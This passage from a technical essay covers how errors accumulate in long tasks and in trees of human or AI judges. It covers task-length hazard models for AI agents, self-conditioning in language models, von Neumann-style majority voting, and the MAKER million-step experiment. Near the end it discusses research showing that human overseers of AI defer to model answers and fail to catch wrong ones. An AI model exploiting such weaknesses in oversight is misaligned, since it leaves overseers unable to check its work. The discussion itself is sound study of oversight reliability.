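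If true claims must pass about four independent steps and 42% of them do, the judges wrongly reject about 19% of sound steps. A more lenient rule passed half the true claims, which still implies that about 15% of sound steps fail. Both figures describe pooled verdicts rather than individual judges, because each verdict combined several ratings and the stricter rule gave great weight to the most sceptical one. Some of the rejected steps were also flawed, and under the lenient rule, mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to 8 of the 12 wrong rejections. Even so, steps that looked small enough to be easy were evidently much harder than the 1% error rate in the running example assumes.

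Under the same lenient rule, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had failed to notice that some evidence was missing. One of the false claims was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political message spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was in fact glad about the spread of the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims looked convincing, and the opposing expert could reply only with quotations, which could not show that something was absent. Omissions are common in spreadsheets too, and accounted for 31% of the errors in one experiment that Panko describes.

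The judges' ratings also varied widely, and for most steps the average rating was above 50%, even when the claim was false. Averaging more ratings would not remove this bias towards belief.

The experiment provides little evidence about how errors grow with depth. Ought could not establish that two-level trees performed differently from one-level trees, and 49 arguments about film reviews are too few to detect a modest difference.

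### How success falls with task length

Accumulation also shows up when the same worker attempts tasks of different lengths. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave AI agents 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and measured the length of each task by the time people needed for it. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the results. An agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of human working time. This is a constant hazard rate, and like radioactive decay it produces a half-life, h:

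probability of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h).

This is the series rule in continuous form. A judge who errs on 1% of steps has a half-life of about 69 steps, so the running example's 1,111 steps span about 16 half-lives. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-day tasks succeeds on a quarter of two-day tasks.

The constant-hazard model predicts that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are 32% as long as those it completes half the time, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that the tasks models could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those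 they completed half the time, compared with the predicted factor of three. Success therefore fell more gradually as tasks got longer than the constant-hazard model predicts, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones.

People's success rate fell even more slowly. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to 25% at three hours, 12.5% at six, and about 6% at twelve, but the actual rate at twelve hours was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, which would help anyone building a tree of human judgments.

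He also pointed out a less encouraging explanation. The data combine people of different ability, which can produce the same curve even if nobody corrects any errors. Suppose half the people have a half-life of 30 minutes and the rest have one of ten hours. On average, they succeed on 51% of 90-minute tasks and 22% of twelve-hour tasks. The weaker workers account for most of the early failures, and nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the stronger ones. A mixture of easy and difficult tasks has the same effect.

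In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. A reanalysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change over time:

probability of success = e^(−(t/λ)^k).

Here λ sets the time scale and k determines how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.37 and a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half, the formula gives a 22% success rate on twelve-hour tasks, which agrees with METR's data. Ord concluded that the hazard declines during a task.

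*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this conclusion does not follow. A fitted Weibull curve can have k below 1 even when the hazard within each task is constant or rising, provided that some tasks are harder than others. In one simulation where every task had a constant hazard but difficulty varied widely between tasks, fitting a single Weibull curve gave k = 0.53, lower than the estimate for real agents.

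Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant within each task, succeeding at a one-hour task four times in a row is as likely as succeeding once at a similar four-hour task. The task length at which four attempts all succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the length at which a single attempt succeeds half the time, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. If the hazard falls during a task, four fresh starts are riskier than one long run, so the two lengths should differ by more than a factor of four. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found a smaller factor, about 2.3 to 2.4.

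Zhao's own estimates gave no evidence that the hazard declines for any agent. For the five strongest agents in the older of METR's two data releases, the hazard appeared to rise. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These results all assume that repeated runs are independent and that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty, which the data cannot confirm. A rising hazard could also mean only that difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time a person needs.

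These estimates concern AI agents, but the argument about mixtures also applies to people. The slow decline in human success is consistent with self-correction but does not prove it. Repeated attempts would be harder to arrange with people, because they remember tasks they have already done. Watching people work would give more direct evidence. METR's researchers did something similar for AI by reading transcripts of failed runs, and judged that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes rather than repeating failed actions.

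### Errors that make further errors more likely

In METR's tasks, the effects of length and difficulty are hard to separate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by using a task in which every step is equally easy. A language model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

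All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by the fifteenth turn, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. Its average error rate over those turns was therefore at least 4.5% per turn. At a constant rate of 1%, it would have taken 69 turns for half the runs to contain a mistake. The error rate rose as the run went on. Old mistakes carried forward do not explain the rise, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

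To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct record, the largest models were still nearly perfect. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest it happens because models learn in training to continue a text the way it has gone so far.

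Larger models were just as susceptible. Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns reduced the effect in models without such reasoning.

A decomposition tree removes that history, since each judge sees only one question and the answers to its sub-questions. This protects the judge from errors on unrelated steps, but not from wrong answers to its own sub-questions. A model that receives ten replies, three of them careless, might reason more carelessly itself. If so, ε would be higher at the nodes that already have wrong inputs, and the recursion in the previous section would underestimate the failure rate. Sinha and colleagues did not test this.

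In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) studied how the accuracy of reasoning models declines as tasks get longer. They gave three models eight repetitive tasks, such as adding long numbers, reversing lists and listing moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, using about 200,000 prompts in all. The series rule fitted the results badly because accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a certain length and then fell steeply.

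Their explanation is that small inaccuracies inside the model build up as it processes more symbols. They do no harm at first, because the model has to output a definite symbol, such as a 7, and a slightly inaccurate 7 is still closer to 7 than to anything else. An error appears only when the accumulated inaccuracy crosses a threshold. In mathematical terms, accuracy is the probability that the sum of m squared random errors, each growing in proportion to the length c, stays below that threshold. When m is 2, the formula is simple:

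accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where r is a noise rate that depends on the model and the task.

The formula fitted nearly all the results well, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When Raju and Netrapalli made the model follow a fixed procedure, the formula fitted again. The evidence for the shape of the curve is stronger than the evidence for the mechanism, because a version in which small inaccuracies accumulate independently fitted about as well as the preferred one, in which they reinforce each other.

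In the following comparison, T is the task length at which a worker succeeds half the time. The curves in this section differ most at lengths far from T.

| Curve | T/10 | T/2 | T | 2T | 4T | 10T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 (AI agents) | 84% | 63% | 50% | 35% | 20% | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 (people) | 74% | 58% | 50% | 41% | 31% | 20% |
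| Build-up to a threshold, m = 2 | over 99.9% | 94% | 50% | 16% | 4% | 0.7% |

Whether splitting a long task helps depends on how the hazard changes during the task. Suppose one worker has a 50% chance of completing a task correctly, and ten fresh workers each do a tenth of it instead, with every piece needing to be right. With a constant hazard, each piece succeeds 93% of the time and all ten succeed 50% of the time, the same as for the single worker. If failure happens only when errors build up to a threshold, each piece is short enough to be nearly perfect, and the ten together almost always succeed. If the hazard falls during a task, splitting makes things worse, because all ten workers have to get through the risky early part. The chance of success drops to 17% with k = 0.6 and to 5% with k = 0.37.

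The results of Sinha and colleagues support using short pieces for models that do not reason before answering. Raju and Netrapalli's results support the same for reasoning models on repetitive tasks, though the real gain would be smaller than the formula suggests. The formula overestimated the accuracy of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at reversing short lists, and if each of the ten pieces succeeded only 99% of the time, the whole would succeed 90% of the time. For people, the effect of splitting depends on why their success falls so slowly. If the reason is that some tasks are harder than others, splitting does not lower the chance of success, provided that the pieces of a task are as hard per minute as the whole. Splitting does lower it if the reason is that some people are better than others, because ten people chosen at random will usually include some weak ones. In the earlier example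 with half-lives of 30 minutes and ten hours, one randomly chosen person completes a task of an hour and a half 51% of the time. If ten randomly chosen people each do nine minutes of it, all ten succeed only 35% of the time. If people also become less likely to fail as they get to know a task, judges in a tree who each see only one small fragment lose that advantage.

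## Voting on every step when judges err independently

An advantage of breaking a task into steps is that each step takes little work to repeat. A designer can put the same question to several judges and take the majority answer. If the judges err independently, adding a few per step can make a tree reliable when it would otherwise almost certainly fail.

The arithmetic comes from early computing. The mathematician von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how accurate a machine can be if every part of it, whether a vacuum tube or a nerve cell, occasionally fails. His basic device runs three copies of a calculation and passes on the answer that at least two of them give. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3η²(1 − η) and all three with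 probability η³, so the majority is wrong with probability

3η² − 2η³.

For η = 1%, this is 0.03%, as in the earlier example of three judges.

### A vote counter that makes mistakes

The component that takes the majority can also fail. If it reverses its output with probability ε, the result is wrong when the counter fails on a correct majority or works properly on a wrong one. The error rate is then

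ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With η and ε both at 1%, the error rate is 1.03%, so three copies with an equally unreliable counter do slightly worse than one copy alone.

A long calculation needs correction many times, so von Neumann applied the formula repeatedly to its own output. If ε is below 1/6, any starting error rate below 50% moves towards a stable level, which is close to ε + 3ε² when ε is small. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate climbs towards 50%, where the output is no better than a coin flip.

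The value 1/6 can be derived by writing η as ½ − x, where x is a copy's margin over a coin flip. The majority of three then has a margin of 1.5x − 2x³, so a vote enlarges a small margin by a factor of at most 1.5. The faulty counter multiplies the margin by 1 − 2ε. When ε is 1/6, that factor is 2/3, which cancels the largest possible gain. If ε is higher, every vote shrinks the margin.

Even when ε is below 1/6, the error rate never settles below ε, because the machine cannot be more reliable than the single component that produces its final output.

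Real calculations also contain steps that combine different inputs, where an error in one input isn't corrected by the others. If a component has three different inputs, each wrong with probability η, its output is wrong with probability at most ε + 3η. Von Neumann alternated such steps with majority votes and found that this kept errors under control if ε was below 0.73%. The final error rate is then about four times ε when ε is very small, and a final rate of 2% requires an ε of 0.41%. For steps with ten inputs, as in the running example, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.08%. A judge who errs 1% of the time would exceed both limits.

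Several rounds of voting after each step would relax the 0.73% limit. The size of the machine is a more serious problem. In this construction, every vote needs three separate copies of everything below it, so each additional layer roughly triples the machine's size. For a calculation 160 layers deep, von Neumann arrived at a factor of about 2 × 10^76, which he compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

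### Bundles of lines

Von Neumann avoided relying on a single last component by never reducing the answer to a single line. In his second construction, a bundle of N lines carries each message. The message is yes if at least 93% of the lines are active and no if at most 7% are, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. One faulty component spoils only one line, and the message stays readable as long as few lines are wrong.

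Each operation uses N components side by side, one for each line, and tends to increase the share of wrong lines, so a further stage has to reduce it. One version of this stage shuffles the lines, groups them in threes and takes the majority of each group. If 21% of the lines are wrong before this stage, about 12% are wrong after it. The shuffling matters because lines with a common origin may share an error, which a vote among them would not correct.

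If ε is below 1.07%, large enough bundles can make the chance of a malfunction as small as the designer likes. For ε = 0.5%, von Neumann estimated the chance of a malfunction in one operation at 2.6 in 1,000 with bundles of 2,000 lines and about 4 in a million with 5,000. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every five microseconds, would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. A quarter more lines would make it 1,600 times as reliable. However, he considered the scheme impractical with the technology of the time.

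### How much noise any design can tolerate

Von Neumann's limits applied to his own constructions, and a better arrangement of components might have tolerated more error. Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, proved that a limit below 50% holds for every formula, which is a tree of components where each output goes to only one other component. A formula whose components have at most k inputs can compute arbitrarily complex functions only if ε is below ½ − 1/(2k), which is one third for three inputs.

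Pippenger explains that the limit exists because the components that correct errors in a computation also fail. Communication theory assumes that the sender and receiver make no mistakes of their own, so a message can get through a channel that garbles 49% of its symbols if the sender repeats it often enough.

*On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller, 1991) showed that von Neumann's 1/6 is the exact limit for three-input components. The argument concerns the simplest possible task, preserving one yes-or-no value. If a function depends on enough inputs, at least one of them has to pass through many components to reach the root. When ε is 1/6 or more, no three-input component preserves that value better than a majority vote, and even a majority vote loses a little information about it each time.

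Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the result to any odd number of inputs, k. The limit is the error rate at which mistakes in counting the votes cancel the largest gain from voting. It is 23.3% for five inputs and 27.1% for seven, and it approaches 50% as k grows. Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, put the limit at 8.9% for a common two-input component that outputs no only if both inputs are yes.

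In these theorems, a formula counts as reliable if it beats a coin flip by some fixed amount on every input, so the 1/6 limit guarantees only that the answer keeps some information. Hajek and Weller also assume that every component fails with probability exactly ε, and some designs rely on this to make errors cancel predictably. If the designer knows only that the failure rate is at most ε, which describes human judges better, the limit for three inputs lies somewhere between 8.4% and 16.7%.

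### The last component in a human tree

In a tree of human judgments, the last component is the person or process that turns the judgments at the root into the answer someone acts on. If a single judge combines the ten answers below the root, that judge is the last component. If that judge errs 1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at least about 1% of the time, even if every other node is perfect.

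If several judges answer the root question and a computer counts their votes, the last component is the counting program, whose error rate is negligible. The same is true at every other node. This is the main reason voting requires far less redundancy with human judges than it did for von Neumann, who had to build his counters from the same unreliable parts as everything else. At ε = 0.5%, von Neumann's figures imply a bundle of nearly 4,000 lines to meet the budget of one error in 20,000 steps, while five human judges and a reliable count are enough.

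If votes are counted reliably, nobody has to repeat whole subtrees either. Three judges can all read the same ten voted answers before they vote on the question above, so three votes per node take three times as much work as one vote, however deep the tree is. But for most open-ended questions, someone has to read the answers and decide which of them agree, and that person can make mistakes too. Voting within the tree also can't prevent the person who asked the original question from misreading the result.

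### Voting on steps or on whole tasks

Running the whole tree three times and comparing the final answers is simpler than voting on every step, but less reliable than a single run. If only one run in 23,000 is free of errors, at least two out of three runs will be free of errors only about once in 180 million attempts.

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, met the same problem when they looked for ways to make computers reliable enough for space travel and military use. Taking the majority of three copies helps only if each copy works more than half the time. In their example, a computer has a 37% chance of completing a mission. Running three complete computers and voting at the end lowers the chance to 31%. Dividing the computer into 60 equally reliable modules, tripling each one and voting after each module raises it to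 95%.

Every vote needs a counter, which can also fail, so making modules smaller helps only up to a point. When Lyons and Vanderkulk assumed counters that work 99.9% of the time, reliability peaked at 98.8% with about 1,000 modules and fell if they divided the computer further. They gave each of the three copies its own counter, so that a faulty counter could affect only one copy. The best module size is roughly the one at which a module fails as often as its counter. For a tree of human judgments, this implies there is little point in making steps so small that comparing the answers causes more errors than giving them.

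If votes are counted reliably, voting after every step works best. Three judges who each err on 1% of steps and vote after every step have a 26% chance of failing to complete 1,000 steps correctly. If they vote less often, and any two faulty results can outvote a correct one, the chance of failure rises to 93% with a vote every 10 steps and to over 99.9% with a vote every 100.

The following table gives the chance of at least one wrong majority in 1,000 steps if the group votes on every step.

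| Judges per step | ε = 1% | ε = 3% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 26% | 93% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 2.6% | 93% |
| 9 | 0.001% | 0.3% | 59% |

The error rate of a single judge still matters a great deal. Five judges at 1% do better than seven at 3%, and at 10% even nine judges voting on every step usually get at least one step wrong. Lyons and Vanderkulk observed that redundancy multiplies the reliability of parts that are already reliable but does little for poor ones.

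These figures assume that every wrong majority makes the final result wrong. If a wrong answer has only a 30% chance of making its parent wrong (q = 0.3), the tree in the running example fails 32% of the time with one judge per step. With three judges per step, it fails about 1.2% of the time, because voting reduces the number of errors and some of the remaining errors don't affect the final result.

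### The lead-by-k vote

Asking a fixed number of judges wastes effort on easy steps. At a 1% error rate, the first three judges are all correct 97% of the time, so a fourth and fifth opinion seldom matter. A lead-by-k vote saves effort by collecting answers one at a time and stopping as soon as one answer has k more votes than any other.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and each vote is right with probability 1 − ε. Take any sequence of votes that ends in a win for the wrong answer. It contains some number of right votes, w, and k more wrong ones, so its probability is (1 − ε)^w · ε^(w+k). Now swap every vote in the sequence. The result is a sequence that ends in a win for the right answer, with probability (1 − ε)^(w+k) · ε^w. The wrong sequence is less likely than its mirror image by a factor of (ε/(1 − ε))^k, whatever w is. Since every losing sequence has exactly one mirror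 image, the same factor applies to the outcomes as a whole, and the probability that the wrong answer wins is

step error = 1 / (1 + ((1 − ε)/ε)^k).

At ε = 1%, the odds that the leading answer is right are 99 to 1 with a lead of one vote, 9,801 to 1 with a lead of two, and about 970,000 to 1 with a lead of three. Each further vote in the lead multiplies the odds by 99.

When the step error is small, the average number of votes is about k/(1 − 2ε), because each vote adds an average of 1 − 2ε to the right answer's lead. The next table lists this average and the chance of at least one wrong decision in 1,000 steps.

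| Required lead | ε = 1% | ε = 3% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 votes, 9.7% | 2.1 votes, 62% | 2.4 votes, nearly 100% |
| 3 | 3.1 votes, 0.1% | 3.2 votes, 2.9% | 3.7 votes, 75% |
| 4 | 4.1 votes, 0.001% | 4.3 votes, 0.1% | 5.0 votes, 14% |
| 5 | 5.1 votes, under 0.001% | 5.3 votes, 0.003% | 6.2 votes, 1.7% |

At a 3% error rate, voting on each step until one answer leads by three votes is almost as accurate as using a panel of seven, and it takes fewer than half as many votes on average. Most steps end after three votes because the first three judges agree, and only the few where they disagree need more.

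The formula also explains why long tasks need only slightly larger leads. To keep whole-task failure below δ over n steps, each step may fail with a probability of about δ/n. The odds ((1 − ε)/ε)^k must therefore reach about n/δ, which gives

k ≈ ln(n/δ) / ln((1 − ε)/ε), rounded up.

If ε is 1% and δ is 5%, the required lead k is 3 for a thousand steps, 4 for a million and 6 for a billion. The lead grows with the logarithm of n, and since there are n steps, the total number of votes grows in proportion to n ln n. For the 1,111 steps of the running example, a lead of three takes about 3,400 votes and leaves a failure rate of about 0.1%, even if every step has to be right.

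For some tasks, no scheme can avoid the logarithmic factor. Reischuk and Schmeltz (1991), in *Reliable computation with noisy circuits and decision trees*, proved that a circuit of noisy components needs on the order of n log n components if there are situations in which changing any one of n inputs would change the output. The same bound applies to the number of noisy questions someone must ask when the schedule of questions is fixed in advance. Results by Gu, Li and Xu imply that letting each question depend on earlier answers removes the logarithmic factor for "any suffices" but not for parity.

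### A million steps without an error

The largest test of step-by-step voting so far used a language model in place of people. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER and gave it the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The aim is to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the researchers required every one to be right.

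Each call to the model covered a single move. The model received only the rules, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The researchers first tested several models on random samples of steps and used the cost formula to estimate what each would cost for a 95% chance of finishing. The open-source model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest estimate, but the online service that ran it was less reliable, so they chose the cheapest proprietary model, gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a separate reasoning phase. More advanced reasoning models had comparable error rates but cost more per call.

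With a required lead of three votes, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. By the formula, three is the right lead for this task if the model errs on between 0.02% and 0.36% of steps, and its error rate was about one in a thousand. A single pass at that rate would contain about a thousand mistakes. Most steps needed only the first three votes, so the whole run took a little over three million votes.

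Meyerson and colleagues also calculated the effect of voting on larger pieces. If the model has to produce m moves before each vote, a completely correct answer becomes rarer as m grows, and the system must generate more answers before enough of them match. The computation required therefore rises exponentially with m. At a 1% error rate, voting on pieces of 100 steps would take about 2.7 times as much computation as voting on single steps, and voting on whole runs of 1,000 steps would take about 23,000 times as much. These estimates are optimistic because they count only the most likely wrong answer as a competitor.

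Several features of the puzzle made the experiment easier than a typical decomposition tree. The instructions told the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. This was the complete strategy, so the model did not have to find one, and nobody had to decide how to split the task. Every step had exactly one right answer, and a program could check whether two answers were identical. The steps were also similar, and because the researchers knew all the answers, they could measure the error rate before choosing k. A planner who asks five people how disruptive a new tram line would be has none of these advantages.

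A smaller experiment by the same group more closely resembled a decomposition tree. gpt-4.1-mini had to multiply large numbers without being given a method. Some calls split a problem into two simpler ones and proposed a way to combine the results, others solved the smallest problems, and others voted on the candidates. Accuracy rose with the number of votes until the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Meyerson and colleagues call these results preliminary. Multiplication also has a single right answer, so the experiment is better evidence about voting on how to split a problem than about voting on matters of opinion.

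### How independent the votes were

All the votes in the main experiment came from one model with the same instructions for each step. They differed only because the model chooses its words partly at random, and the randomness was set low. To check whether the model's errors coincided, the researchers ran it twice on the same 10,000 steps and found that no step went wrong both times.

Finding no repeated mistakes between two runs is limited evidence that errors are independent. At an error rate of one in a thousand, each run of about 10,000 steps would contain about ten mistakes. If each mistake in one run had a 25% chance of recurring in the other, far above the 0.1% expected under independence, there would still be a 6% chance of seeing no repeats.

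The full run was a better test because it had a hundred times as many steps. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every step, the first two votes would both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps. When the researchers accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, they found many more such steps. MAKER therefore discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words) or in the wrong format, and asked again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model had misread the position and then argued in circles. These answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them and the badly formatted ones removed some of the coinciding errors.

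It did not remove all of them. Step 10,241 took 18 votes to decide. For an answer to be exactly three votes ahead at that point, at least eight of the 18 votes must have been wrong, though the model normally errs about once in a thousand steps. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model read one stack upside down, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it.

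These answers gave the same wrong move but put disk 13 in different places in the stack. The system compared positions as well as moves, so it counted them as two different answers and split the wrong votes between them. If it had compared only the moves, the right and wrong answers would have been within two votes of each other after 18 votes. The right answer pulled further ahead when the researchers drew more samples, so the model was still right more often than not on this step. If the model had misread the stack slightly more often and always in the same way, extra votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

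## What voting cannot fix when judges make the same mistakes

On hard questions, meaning those that most judges get wrong, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 60% of judges would get a yes-or-no question wrong, a majority vote is wrong 68% of the time with five judges, 83% with 21, and 98% with 101.

### The share of hard questions

Let h be the share of steps that are hard questions. Suppose the panels are so large that the majority is always wrong on these steps and always right on the rest. The error rate per step is then h, and adding judges cannot lower it. If every step must be right and hard questions turn up at random,

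whole-task failure = 1 − (1 − h)^n.

This is the series rule with h in place of ε, so h must stay within the per-step budget. For a 95% chance of success over 1,000 steps, no more than about one question in 20,000 can be hard. If one in 1,000 is hard, the task fails 63% of the time, however many judges vote.

The average error rate is a poor guide to h. Judges who err on 1% of steps may face no hard questions, or hard questions could make up nearly 2% of the steps if just over half the judges miss each one and nobody errs on anything else. To stay within the budget, judges with a 1% error rate can make at most one in 200 of their errors on hard questions, and the rest must be slips that most other judges would avoid.

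Showing that h is low enough takes a lot of testing, as it does for ε. To be 95% confident that fewer than one question in 20,000 is hard, a tester would have to give a panel about 60,000 questions with known answers and find no hard ones. If a question also misled the people who wrote the answer key, the test would count the panel's wrong answer as correct. Software engineers face a similar problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

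The 50% threshold applies to yes-or-no questions, where all wrong answers agree. With more possible answers, the wrong votes may split. In *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987) analysed votes in which the most common answer wins. If there are r possible answers, voters err independently and all wrong answers are equally likely, adding voters helps as long as each is right more than 1/r of the time. Under these conditions, a large enough panel choosing among four answers will be reliable even if each member is right only 40% of the time. However, McAllister and colleagues warn that if voters strongly favour one wrong answer, a question can behave as if it had only two answers. With many possible answers, large panels therefore fail when voters are more likely to choose a particular wrong answer than the right one.

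### Difficulty that varies from question to question

Judges can have many errors in common even if no question misleads most of them. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides each output. The argument applies equally to judges. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen judge errs on a particular question. Two judges who answer it separately both err with probability θ². Averaged over all questions, the probability is

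P(both err) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

If θ is the probability that a judge gets a given question wrong, two judges working separately will both be wrong on a randomly chosen question with probability E[θ]² + Var(θ). E[θ] is the average error rate, ε, and Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between questions. Independent errors would give only ε², so errors are independent only if all questions are equally difficult. When difficulty varies, the judges' errors coincide more often, even if they never confer or share a teacher.

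In every row of the following table, judges err on 1% of questions. The last four columns give the chance of at least one wrong majority in 1,000 steps.

| Difficulty of the questions | Two judges both err | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1% on every question | 0.01% | 26% | 1.0% | 0.001% | 0 |
| θ = 10% on one in ten, 0 on the rest | 0.1% | 94% | 58% | 8.5% | 0 |
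| θ = 60% on one in 1,000, 0.94% on the rest | 0.045% | 60% | 50% | 52% | 63% |

In the second row, voting still works but takes more judges. In the third row, a panel of five does best. Adding judges up to that size mostly corrects ordinary slips, but adding more mostly raises the chance that the panel gets the hard questions wrong. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a similar case in which seven versions of a program did better than any other number. They also proved that as the panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of questions with θ above ½, plus half the share with θ exactly ½.

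Two judges err together more than twice as often in the second row as in the third, but a large enough panel can remove the errors only in the second row. Measuring how often pairs of judges err together therefore shows that errors are not independent, but not whether more voting will help.

Even moderately uneven difficulty can greatly increase the number of versions needed. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, programs fail on an average of two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of them to fail. Five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but with the uneven difficulty it takes 17.

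### When one judge influences another

A second judge often knows the first judge's answer, which adds another source of shared errors. Engineers who assess nuclear plants commonly model this dependence with formulas from THERP, a human reliability handbook by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann (1983). The formulas give the probability that a second person fails, given that the first has failed, at five levels of dependence. N is the second person's ordinary error rate. The last column gives the chance that both people err on the same step at least once in 1,000 steps.

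| Dependence | Formula | Second person also fails, N = 1% | Both fail on a step | At least once in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 0.01% | 10% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% | 0.06% | 45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% | 0.15% | 78% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% | over 99.9% |

At low dependence, the formula in effect assumes that the second person repeats the first person's failure one time in 20 and otherwise works independently. The fraction rises to one in seven at moderate dependence and one in two at high dependence. These fractions are conventions based on expert judgment, so the table is better for showing how sensitive a check is to dependence than for predicting the failure rate of a particular pair.

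Even low dependence between two people's errors makes a large difference. With low dependence, the second person repeats at least 5% of the first person's errors, however careful they are otherwise. To keep the chance of a joint error in 1,000 steps to 5%, each person can then err on only about 0.1% of steps, compared with 0.7% if their errors were independent.

Double-checking in hospitals shows how easily a second opinion can lose its independence. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2020) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses, but only 36, or 1%, received an independent check. In over 90% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Double-checking had no significant association with errors where it was required, but where it was optional, the doses that nurses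 chose to double-check had fewer errors. The study was observational, so more careful nurses may have chosen to check more often. It also provides little evidence about how well independent checks would work, since there were so few of them.

People who oversee AI systems can be influenced by the answer they are supposed to judge. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show benefits from a simple oversight protocol. They suggest that evaluators may have done well partly by answering questions themselves when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they did not. In the main new experiment, participants researched the questions online and became more confident in the system's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage for either of the simple protocols they tested,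 but caution that this is only weak evidence about scalable oversight in general.

Voting does little to correct the errors of judges who defer in this way. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of questions. Each of five judges knows the answer to 60% of the questions, independently of the others, and accepts the model's answer on the rest. Each judge is then wrong 2% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of the five would be wrong 0.008% of the time. Instead, the majority is wrong 1.6% of the time, because whenever the model is wrong, there is a 32% chance that at least three judges do not know the answer and accept the model's.

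### Separate workers who made the same mistakes

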